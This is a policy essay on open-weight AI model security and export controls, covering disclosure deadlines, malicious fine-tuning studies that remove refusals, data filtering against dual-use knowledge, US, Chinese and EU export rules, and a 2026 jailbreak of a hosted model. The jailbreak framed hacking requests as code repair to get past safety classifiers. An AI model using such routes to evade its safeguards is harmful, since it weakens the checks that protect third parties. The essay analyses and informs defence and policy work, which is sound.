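The developer of a hosted model can often stop a jailbreak without changing the weights, by filtering requests or closing accounts, and can retrain the model if that is not enough. The fix may be imperfect, since attackers look for variants and a strict filter can block legitimate requests. But the developer can try again the next day, and each change reaches every customer, including the attacker, at the same time.

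When the weights are public, the developer can only offer a new version, and switching to it takes users more work than installing an ordinary patch. A software patch may change a few lines of code, whereas retraining can change weights throughout the file. Users may therefore have to download the whole model again, which is more than a terabyte for a model the size of Kimi K3. A company that fine-tuned the old version has to repeat the fine-tuning and test its product again. Retraining may also change behavior unrelated to the flaw, so a cautious business could reasonably put off the switch.

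However, many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can fix a model for their own customers just as the developer of a closed model can. Transluce may notify these hosts, as well as developers, of security flaws that could affect them. Notifying a modest number of companies could therefore protect many ordinary users, though not people threatened by someone who runs a private copy.

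| Flaw | Who usually suffers | Effect of a corrected version on downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in the loading code | The holder of the weights | Works like any software patch |
| Backdoor | The holder and the holder's customers | Works if the holder hears of the problem and replaces the file |
| Jailbreak | Companies that offer the model to the public, and third parties | Helps those companies; does nothing about a holder who wants the old behavior |
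| Harmful capability | Third parties | Practically none, since a holder who wants the capability keeps the old file |

Disclosure deadlines work differently for downloadable models. Transluce will generally publish a security flaw within 60 days of telling the developer about it. This deadline pushes the developer of a hosted model to fix the flaw, so users should be safe by the time it is published. But copies of the weights that people have already downloaded remain vulnerable. Transluce therefore reserves the right to withhold details that would mainly help malicious actors, especially for open-weight models and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch.

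Keeping a jailbreak secret offers limited protection, because people who have the weights can train the refusals away and don't need a jailbreak. It is probably more important to withhold any dangerous answers that the researchers got from the model while testing it.

### Safeguards that survive release

Since developers can do little after release, researchers have looked for safeguards in the weights that survive attempts to remove them. Safeguards added at the end of training have mostly performed poorly, and a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo them. Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, because a model can't easily reproduce what it wasn't trained on.

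In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). The models had the same design, but some were trained on the full data and others on data filtered to remove documents on dual-use biology. The filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. In the strict version, the researchers discarded all flagged documents, 8.42% of those in the main training phase. In a milder version, a small classifier model checked the flagged documents in the final phase and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

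The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered ones, with no loss of unrelated abilities. Next, they attacked the models by training them on biothreat-related text. The filtered models substantially resisted attacks of up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand.

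This is the best result so far for a safeguard in open weights, but it has limits. The attack used about 0.05% as much text as the original training, so a determined attacker could use more. O'Brien and colleagues' models were also small, and the unfiltered one scored only 50% on a test where guessing would score 25%. A much larger model might piece together what the filter had removed. Filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, for example through a search tool. A second technique, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped with this, but no defense in the study withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents. Filtering seems to hinder people who rely on the model's own knowledge more than people who already have the relevant papers.

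OpenAI took a different approach with gpt-oss, its open-weight release of August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. The attacker they imagined had technical expertise, suitable data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests, then trained it further on biology tasks with access to a web browser and on practice hacking challenges from security competitions.

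The biology version of gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3, an earlier closed OpenAI model, on one of the company's internal tests and lower on the others. OpenAI had already rated o3 below its high-risk threshold. In tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the biology version did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same malicious training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. They concluded that the release might add slightly to biological capabilities but would not substantially advance the frontier.

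They also reported that although OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's training data, the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, which tried to remove nearly everything on the topic. Half of a large dataset may still be plenty to learn from, so a developer probably has to filter thoroughly to get much benefit.

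A worst-case test also becomes outdated. Wallace and colleagues measured what OpenAI could get the model to do with 2025 methods. As training methods and search tools improve, an attacker in 2028 may get more capability from the same weights. OpenAI can repeat the test, but if the result changes, it can't do much about copies already in circulation.

The newest evidence comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced in October 2026 and describes in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* as K3 with much more training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as this training grew. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, where the model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary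 programming tasks.

Moonshot then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the target run code the model had chosen. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and the original K3 had solved 33.3%. The new training alone would have raised the score by about 57 points, and the cuts lowered it by fewer than 10.

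Removing data did much less here than in *Deep Ignorance*. One likely reason is that Moonshot started from K3, which had already learned from whatever was in its training data. Another is that hacking is close to ordinary programming. Someone who can repair a memory error in the Linux kernel knows much of what is needed to exploit one, whereas a chatbot can be useful for most purposes without knowing how to modify a biological virus. The 81% also describes the model as released, before anyone has tried to train the missing skill back in.

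Moonshot defends the release by comparing the model with those already available. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and Moonshot says the model is still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also reports that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash had already scored 85.7% on the same test. The usual weakness of this marginal-risk argument is that small increases in risk add up. But the argument gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to, and other developers could publish the same comparison with and without the removed data.

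British and American government evaluators found that the safeguards in the previous model, K3, did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, according to NIST, the US standards institute. In their simulated attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

### Product duties that carry over to weights

A manufacturer's duties before sale apply quite well to model weights, but testing has to go further than usual. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a rigorous assessment should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify the model. A car maker doesn't normally have to test what happens after the owner removes the brakes, but the equivalent test is sensible for open weights because removing the safeguards is so inexpensive. A regulator could also require the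 developer to report what dangerous material it removed from the training data, publish the weights in a file format that can't run hidden code, and provide an address for flaw reports.

The developer could also release the model only as a hosted service at first, while the developer can still fix flaws for every user. Moonshot opened its hosted version of K3.1 Pro on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4, at most twelve days later. That is much shorter than the 60 days Transluce normally allows a developer for a single security flaw. A longer hosted period would give outside researchers time to find problems and the developer time to retrain the model before copies spread. But it would delay researchers and companies who need the weights, and it might not reveal flaws that appear only after fine-tuning.

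The duty to inform users still works after release. A developer can publish an advisory that names the affected versions, write to the companies that host the model, and stop offering the old file. The duty to provide free security updates is still useful when the holder of the weights is the victim, as with a backdoor or the email trick that makes an AI assistant send out confidential files. The 24-hour warning to the authorities under the Cyber Resilience Act could be useful even when no repair is possible, because other defenders can prepare.

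The duty to repair has almost no effect on a harmful capability, even if the developer complies fully and on time. Legal controls on such capabilities have to apply before the developer uploads the weights.

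## How do export-control rules treat model weights?

In December 2026 neither the US nor the EU export-control list had an entry for model weights, and China was consulting on rules that would cover some of them. In January 2025 the United States had adopted an entry for the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it never enforced the entry and removed it in November 2026. The text is still worth studying as the most detailed attempt so far to write weights into export law.

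Export control has one clear advantage over a duty to repair, because a company needs the license before it transfers the weights, while it still controls every copy. But it also has a large gap, because publishing weights usually takes them outside export control under US rules.

### Licenses, deemed exports and published technology

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the President control exports to protect national security and foreign policy, mainly through the Commerce Department. The act authorizes Commerce to keep a list of controlled items, require licenses for them and investigate violations, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security does this work.

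A company that wants to send something abroad first checks whether the item matches an entry on the Commerce Control List. If it does, the entry shows which destinations need a license and whether any standing exception applies. If the company needs a license and no exception applies, it applies to the bureau, which reviews some applications with a presumption of approval and others with a presumption of denial. The same rules cover a "reexport" from one foreign country to another and some transfers within a foreign country. An item with no specific entry usually needs no license, unless it is going to a prohibited user, use or destination.

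Sharing controlled technology can count as an export even if the technology never leaves the country. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to an engineer who is an Indian citizen without US permanent residence, US law treats this as an export to India, called a deemed export. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so a strict rule could require a company to get a license before giving some of its own staff access to model weights.

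US export controls exclude "published" technology and software, which anyone may obtain and pass on. Library books, papers presented at open conferences and files on public websites can all qualify, even though foreign armies can read them too. The exclusion exists partly because licensing can do little to control information that is already public, and partly because the Constitution protects speech.

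Regulators have made exceptions to the exclusion for published material. The control list treats encryption software differently from other software, stating that the government controls it "because of its functional capacity, and not because of any informational value". The rules also control certain computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun, even after someone has posted them online. The same reasoning could apply to weights, which people run rather than read. The exclusion is therefore partly a policy choice, and the bureau could have written an exception for weights, subject to constitutional limits.

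### What entry 4E091 covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of the rule was about advanced chips, but it also created entry 4E091, which covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations, and required a license to send them to any country. Parameters meant any value a model learns in training, including its weights.

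The "4" in the code stands for computers and the "E" for technology, which in export law means information needed to develop, make or use something. The bureau could have used "D", for software, and the rule's introduction describes AI models as software programs. The choice had a practical effect because the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not compiled software.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave several reasons for controlling weights rather than the rest of a model. Model designs and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, but they produce meaningless output without trained weights. Training new weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. Weights are also easy to copy, so a single diverted copy could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything a model can do.

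The rule therefore focused on where weights were stored. It placed no new restrictions on apps or programming interfaces, so a company in Kenya could have used an American model over the internet without a license, even if it could not have received the weights. Commerce's June 2026 order to Anthropic covered access as well as files.

To decide whether a model reached the threshold, a developer had to add up the operations used to train it, including those for fine-tuning but not those for collecting and sorting the data. The entry's technical notes derive the formula 6 × N × D from a simple model, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training examples, which are tokens for a language model. A model that uses all of its one trillion parameters on every token, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over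 the threshold.

The bureau also anticipated that developers might use one model to write training data for another. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the generating model was closed, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it. Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on text written by its older closed model, which took 8 × 10^25 to train. Neither model reaches the threshold alone, but the new one's total is at least 1.2 × 10^26, so it needs a license.

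### The published exclusion and its side effects

Entry 4E091 did not cover published weights. A US developer would have needed a license to send a large closed model to one bank in Brazil, and the bureau would probably have refused it. But the developer could have posted the same file for anyone to download without a license.

The Bureau of Industry and Security deliberately left open-weight models out of the rule. In January 2025 it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also said open weights benefited safety researchers and small companies, which had used them to build many of the leading translation apps. It concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and promised to keep watching. This judgment was reasonable for the models of the time, but the rule gave the bureau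 no way to stop a dangerous release if its judgment changed.

The exclusion also worked against cautious developers. A company that gives its weights to twenty vetted researchers and forbids them to share the file has not published the weights, so it would have needed licenses for any of those researchers who work for institutions outside the allied countries. It would have needed no license to release the weights to everyone immediately. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has a similar side effect.

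A second note to the entry also exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model. The bureau reasoned that nobody has much incentive to steal a closed model if a better one is available for free.

Suppose someone publishes a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and matching it with the most efficient published methods would take the same number. The entry would then have worked as follows.

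| Model | Training operations | License needed to send it abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| The published model | 3 × 10^26 | No, because anyone can download it |
| A smaller closed model | 2 × 10^26 | No, because it took fewer than 3 × 10^26 operations |
| A larger closed model | 4 × 10^26 | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| A private model built on the published one with modest further training | 5 × 10^25 added | No |
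| A private model built on the published one with extensive further training | 10^26 added | Yes, unless an exception applies |

The day before the publication, the smaller closed model would still have needed a license. Its developer did nothing to change that.

The last two rows follow from a rule on derived models. A developer could train published weights further and keep the result private without it becoming subject to export controls, as long as the extra training stayed within a limit. The limit was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. In this example, the 25% figure is higher, at 7.5 × 10^25. The rule's introduction gives the fixed amount as 2 × 10^25, but the entry itself gives 2.5 × 10^25.

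The note counted the operations a developer would need to match the published model using the best published techniques, not the operations the publisher actually used. If the published model came from a wasteful training run, and an efficient developer could match it with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, the closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would still have been controlled. If a company instead used secret, unusually efficient methods to train and publish a strong model with only 5 × 10^25 operations, and others needed 2 × 10^26 to match it, the exclusion would have risen to 2 × 10^26.

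It also didn't matter who published the model, so Moonshot could have narrowed the scope of an American control by uploading weights in Beijing. If the bureau's benchmarks had shown a gap between open and closed models like the four to seven months that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated for cyber capabilities, each new closed model might have been controlled for only that long. A few months can be useful for preparing defenses, so this isn't necessarily a failure for a rule meant to slow the spread of the most advanced models, but it is much weaker protection than "worldwide license requirement" suggests.

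### Allied companies, employees and foreign-made models

Under the entry's main exception, companies based in the United States or in 18 allied countries and territories, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, could receive controlled weights without a license. They had to store the weights in a facility that met certain security requirements and was not in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

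Whether a company needed a license depended on where it or its ultimate parent was headquartered. A French company could have kept the weights in a secure data center in India without one, but an Indian company would have needed a license to keep them in France, and the Bureau of Industry and Security would have reviewed its application with a presumption of denial. The bureau thought such strict rules were necessary because one leak could spread a model everywhere. But the rules also covered countries that are not hostile to the United States, such as India and Brazil, where companies would have had to rely on hosted access or open models, many of which are Chinese.

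The bureau did not require a license for deemed exports to foreign nationals who were permanent, regular employees of companies based in the United States or the allied countries. A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at an American AI company could have worked with its weights in California without a license, but a visiting academic might not have qualified for the exemption. The exemption spared AI companies a serious disruption, but it also meant that the entry did little to reduce the risk of an employee taking the weights.

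The rule also covered models that no American had worked on. Under a foreign direct product rule, the United States claims control over some foreign goods because their makers used American technology. The bureau applied such a rule to closed weights above the threshold if the developer had trained them abroad on US-controlled advanced chips. A company in Abu Dhabi that trained such a model on controlled Nvidia chips would have needed US permission to send the weights to Kenya, unless an exception applied. Moving the model to other chips for further training would not have removed the control.

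This kind of rule works reasonably well for chips, which few factories can make and which pass through customs. It is harder to apply to weights, because a file can cross a border in hours without a customs record, and the bureau would often have had to rely on the developer's account of which chips it used. The bureau could still have punished a company that needed American chips or customers, but a developer that needed neither would have had little reason to apply for a license.

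The Bureau of Industry and Security also gave cloud providers a role in enforcement. It added a warning sign to its guidance for exporters that applied when a provider helped train a model above the threshold for a customer whose parent company was outside the allied group. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. This is sensible because a cloud provider can see a very large training job while it is running, and the government usually can't.

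### What became of the entry

Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind and replace it. A press release cannot repeal a regulation, so the rule still existed, although many people concluded that it was gone.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 to examine the announcement, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In its decision of May 12, 2026, GAO noted that the rule was still legally in effect and still in the Code of Federal Regulations. It found that the planned rescission was not yet a final action, but that the refusal to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Pillsbury observed that companies had to decide for themselves how much compliance risk to accept. They faced that risk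 because officials could change their minds about enforcing a rule that was still law.

The Commerce Department took a long time to formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the department sent a final rule for White House review on February 26, 2026 and had withdrawn it by mid-March. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a different rule in force since November 19, rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and confirms that the government never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) lists entry 4E091 among the parts removed. Commentary that called the entry repealed was therefore wrong for about eighteen months, until the November rule took effect.

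The new rule focuses on the computing power needed to make and run models. Data centers anywhere in the world can already rent advanced chips to Chinese companies without any chip entering China. Exporters now need a license to supply controlled chips to a data center if they know it will provide a significant amount of computing to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, which is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That many chips would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the control applies far below the scale of the largest training runs. Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold must get a license within 90 days to continue.

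Controls on chips may delay future models, but they do not restrict existing weights. An American company may now send unpublished weights to most foreign customers without a license unless another restriction applies. The government can still act against particular companies, as it did with Anthropic in June. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes an administration framework that works in practice as a licensing system for AI models. As of mid-October, the government had not published the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it restricted sharing them with other governments. Entry 4E091 had many flaws, but it was public, so companies could work out whether it applied to them.

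### China's draft

China controls technology exports through a catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies. In *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement No. 48, 2026), issued on October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, AI agents and computing clusters. The other 17 are in medicine and solar power.

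China's Ministry of Commerce describes the proposed controls in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a set of answers to reporters published the same day. The prohibited list would include AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code. AI-assisted discovery of software flaws would be restricted, so exporters would need a license. Most of the proposed entries have specific technical thresholds, and the ministry expects the great majority of AI technology to remain free to export.

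A restricted model would count as exported if the technology moved from China to another country. Selling access through an API, an app or a website would not count, but installing the model on a foreign customer's servers would. A Chinese company that installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad could get an automatic license, because the ministry considers the risk there easier to control. The ministry also exempts lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. This exemption does not fit the general test very well, since weights on a foreign phone have left China. The ministry probably judged that small models are less dangerous and that Chinese phone makers need to be able to sell their phones abroad.

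The ministry treats open-weight release as a kind of technology export that deserves an automatic license, and describes the process as close to "export on filing". Technology already public through an open-source release or an academic paper would be outside the controls.

A developer can publish under either the US or the Chinese approach, but China's automatic license requires the developer to tell the government first, while the government can still object. Officials could also later stop making the license automatic for some models without needing a new legal power. The American entry had no comparable step. China's approach gives the state much more influence over what its companies publish, including for reasons unrelated to safety.

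The ministry offers automatic licenses only for restricted technologies, not prohibited ones, so a developer needs to know which category its model is in. A general model with strong hacking skills, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, can help users find flaws, which resembles the restricted technology, and may also help them write malicious code, which resembles the prohibited one. If regulators apply the prohibition to any general model with these skills, they could stop many of China's best open releases. Applying it only to systems that developers build for attacks would fit better with the ministry's stated support for open source.

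Comments closed on November 15. Until a final catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before they export any of the listed technologies, including exports already under way on October 16. They must identify the recipient, the country, the technology and its intended use. Registration applies to transfers of ownership, licenses for use abroad and cases where a foreign owner takes over the technology. An open-weight release comes with a license that people abroad can use, so it might require registration. This question mattered immediately because Moonshot had promised to publish K3.1 Pro's weights within this period.

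### The European Union

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation (Regulation 2021/821) has a common list of controlled goods, software and technology. The list mostly follows what governments agree in international groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. A 2025 update added items such as quantum computers and advanced chips, but the list has no entry for model weights, so a European developer normally needs no license to send weights outside the EU.

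The Regulation can also apply to items that aren't on the list. An exporter needs a license if the authorities tell it that an item may be for use in weapons of mass destruction, or for a military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that knows of such a use must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a license. These rules could apply to a company that sends unpublished weights to a foreign weapons laboratory. Member states can also control unlisted items on grounds of public security or human rights, so a single government could control weights without waiting for the others. The Regulation has no general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule.

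Like US law, EU law excludes technology in the public domain from the controls on listed items. It is less clear whether a person needs a license to put listed technology there. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export license before sending a paper on a more transmissible form of bird flu to an American journal. A Dutch court agreed with the government in 2013, but an appeals court set the ruling aside in 2015 without settling whether he had needed the license. If the EU ever added weights to its list, a developer might need a license for the first upload even though later copying would not require one. That would be closer to China's draft than to the American rule.

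| Act | US entry 4E091 (never enforced, now removed) | China's draft, for restricted models | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending unpublished weights to a foreign customer | License above the threshold, with an exception for allied companies | License, automatic in some lower-risk cases | Usually no license, since weights are not on the list |
| Publishing weights for the first time | No license | Automatic license | No license at present |
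| Copying weights that are already public | Not controlled | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| Selling hosted access | No new restriction | Not a technology export | No specific control |

### Is training compute a good threshold?

In entry 4E091, the Bureau of Industry and Security used training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, as a measure of how dangerous the model might be. It chose this measure for practical reasons. For a given design, more compute generally produces a better model. Developers also set a compute budget before training, so they can tell in advance whether they will need a license. Tests of dangerous capabilities come later, cost more and depend on how hard the testers try.

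The bureau chose 10^26 operations because models below that level were already in use around the world, while government experts expected the next generation to make serious misuse much easier. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If the entry had still existed, and Anthropic had counted only each model's own training, it would not have covered several of the models it was meant for. The rule on training data from other models might have covered some of them, depending on how much of that data Anthropic used.

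Kaplan attributes recent progress more to better methods than to larger training runs. As methods improve, a fixed compute threshold becomes less useful. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025 would take a quarter of that in January 2027. The government could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then also cover more and more harmless models.

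The note on published models had a related and arguably worse flaw. In its introduction, the bureau describes the note as excluding closed models that are less powerful than the best open one, but the text of the note compares operations instead of abilities. In the earlier example, matching the best published model requires 3 × 10^26 operations. A company with better secret methods could train a much stronger model with 2 × 10^26, and that model would escape control. The bureau itself says in the introduction that closed developers get more from the same compute because of secret improvements in their methods, which is why the comparison would fail.

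Training compute is also a poor measure of what a model can do in a particular field. The filtered and unfiltered models in *Deep Ignorance* took nearly the same amount of computing to train, so an export official who looked only at training operations could not have told which ones contained more knowledge of dual-use biology. The count also excludes computing spent when the model runs, although many models can solve harder problems when they run longer.

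Outsiders also have trouble checking how much compute a developer used. Kaplan writes that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. A regulator would need access to the developer's records, and a developer just below the threshold would have a strong incentive to count in its own favor.

Compute is still useful to regulators. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports controlling chips better than it supports classifying finished weights by the total compute used to train them. A regulator could also use a fairly low compute threshold to decide which developers must report and test their models, then use the test results to decide which weights need a license. A wrong guess would then lead to some unnecessary testing rather than a blocked export or an unexamined dangerous model. China's draft partly takes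 this approach by naming functions such as finding software flaws, but officials would still have to decide when a general-purpose model is good enough at one of them to count. The American bureau also promised to consider better measures as they became available, but it removed the entry before adopting any.

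## What happens when a security flaw is handled as an export matter?

When officials treat a security flaw as an export matter, they decide who may receive a technology. That does not repair the flaw, and it can hinder the people who would. Governments have done this in two cases relevant to AI models. In 2013, the 41 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control tools for breaking into computers. Their wording also covered the private reports that researchers send to software makers, and the countries took four years to exempt those reports. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to respond to a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The department acted within about a day of hearing about the jailbreak, and Anthropic took the model offline worldwide for 18 days.

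### The 2013 control on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that keep a common list of weapons and dual-use technologies to control. It is not a treaty, and each member applies the list through its own export law. During the Arab Spring, the public learned that repressive governments were using commercial Western software to spy on dissidents. Campaigners pressed for limits on sales of this software, and in 2013 Britain and France persuaded the other members to add "intrusion software" to the list, as Hinck recounts in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2018).

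Software counted as intrusion software if it was designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and either extracted data or made a program run an outsider's instructions. The members controlled the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, such as the console a spyware company sells to a police force, but not the software itself, so a victim could still take an infected laptop abroad. They also controlled the technology needed to develop intrusion software, which caused most of the trouble. A developer of such software has to know about a flaw and how to exploit it, and a good vulnerability report explains both.

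The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed American version, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), would have required a license to send these items anywhere except Canada. The bureau said the controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers and network-capable devices". It planned to refuse licenses by default for anything with "zero-day exploit capabilities" (a zero-day is a flaw that the maker does not yet know about).

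Suppose a researcher in Texas had found a flaw in a German company's router and written a short program to prove it. Under normal disclosure practice, she would send both to the company in confidence. Under the proposal, she might have needed a license to do that and another to discuss the work with an Indian colleague in the same office. Officials might have presumed against granting either license because the flaw was new. She could have posted everything online without a license, since the controls exclude published information. The proposal, like entry 4E091, would therefore have required permission for the more careful course. The bureau estimated that an application would take 58 minutes to prepare, but the router would have stayed vulnerable while she waited for a decision.

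Security companies such as Symantec and FireEye also objected that the definition might cover some of their own protective products, which hook into a system and change how its programs run. The bureau had asked in its proposal whether the rule would harm legitimate research, and it received so many hostile answers that it withdrew the proposal. The United States then asked the other Wassenaar members to narrow the control. They refused in December 2016 and agreed a year later.

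The 2017 amendment limited the software control to "command and control" of intrusion software, which describes a spyware console much better than a researcher's test program. It also exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response, so whether a file needs a license can depend on why someone sends it. The members added that governments could still check whether exporters were complying. The United States adopted the control with both exemptions in 2021, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*.

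The control had some effect on the trade it targeted. VUPEN, a French company that sold zero-day exploits, responded to the 2013 text by announcing that it would sell only to approved agencies in approved countries, Just Security reported. But Hinck notes that reports kept emerging of European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators. The damage to American researchers was mostly hypothetical, because the bureau published a draft and listened to objections before anyone had to apply for a license. European researchers were more exposed, because the EU had added the unamended text to its control list in 2015.

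### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted organizations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screened its conversations and sent requests that looked like hacking to an older, weaker model instead.

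Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards and reported it to the company. The technique essentially presented security work as ordinary code repair. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with the White House about something else, and officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw the models.

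A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a license before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The license requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had shut down both models for everyone by 10 p.m.

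On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and public access to Fable returned the next day.

DW reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It had also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

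Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement, which referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. The main technical change Anthropic reported was the new classifier, which sits outside the model. Commerce had placed export controls on the whole model because of a weakness in the filters around it, and Anthropic dealt with that weakness much as any hosted-service provider would.

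### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's side on social media. He said the jailbreak unlocked Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. The administration then issued the order "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware). According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks described the jailbreak as giving access to a working "cyber weapon".

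Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, called the jailbreak narrow. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that other public models could find the same minor, previously known flaws without a jailbreak. After two more weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that several less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. All eight other models that Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that Commerce could not have switched off.

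Anthropic had also asked Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had helped negotiate the 2017 Wassenaar amendment, to review Amazon's report. Kahn (2026) reports in *'Fix this code'* that she found the technique did not unlock the most dangerous abilities of Mythos, such as chaining several flaws into a complete attack. She did not consider the behavior a flaw, because defenders need a model that can repair software and test the repair. She warned that any attempt to fix the behavior would make Fable worse for them. Anthropic did produce a fix, a new classifier, and concedes that it blocks more harmless coding requests.

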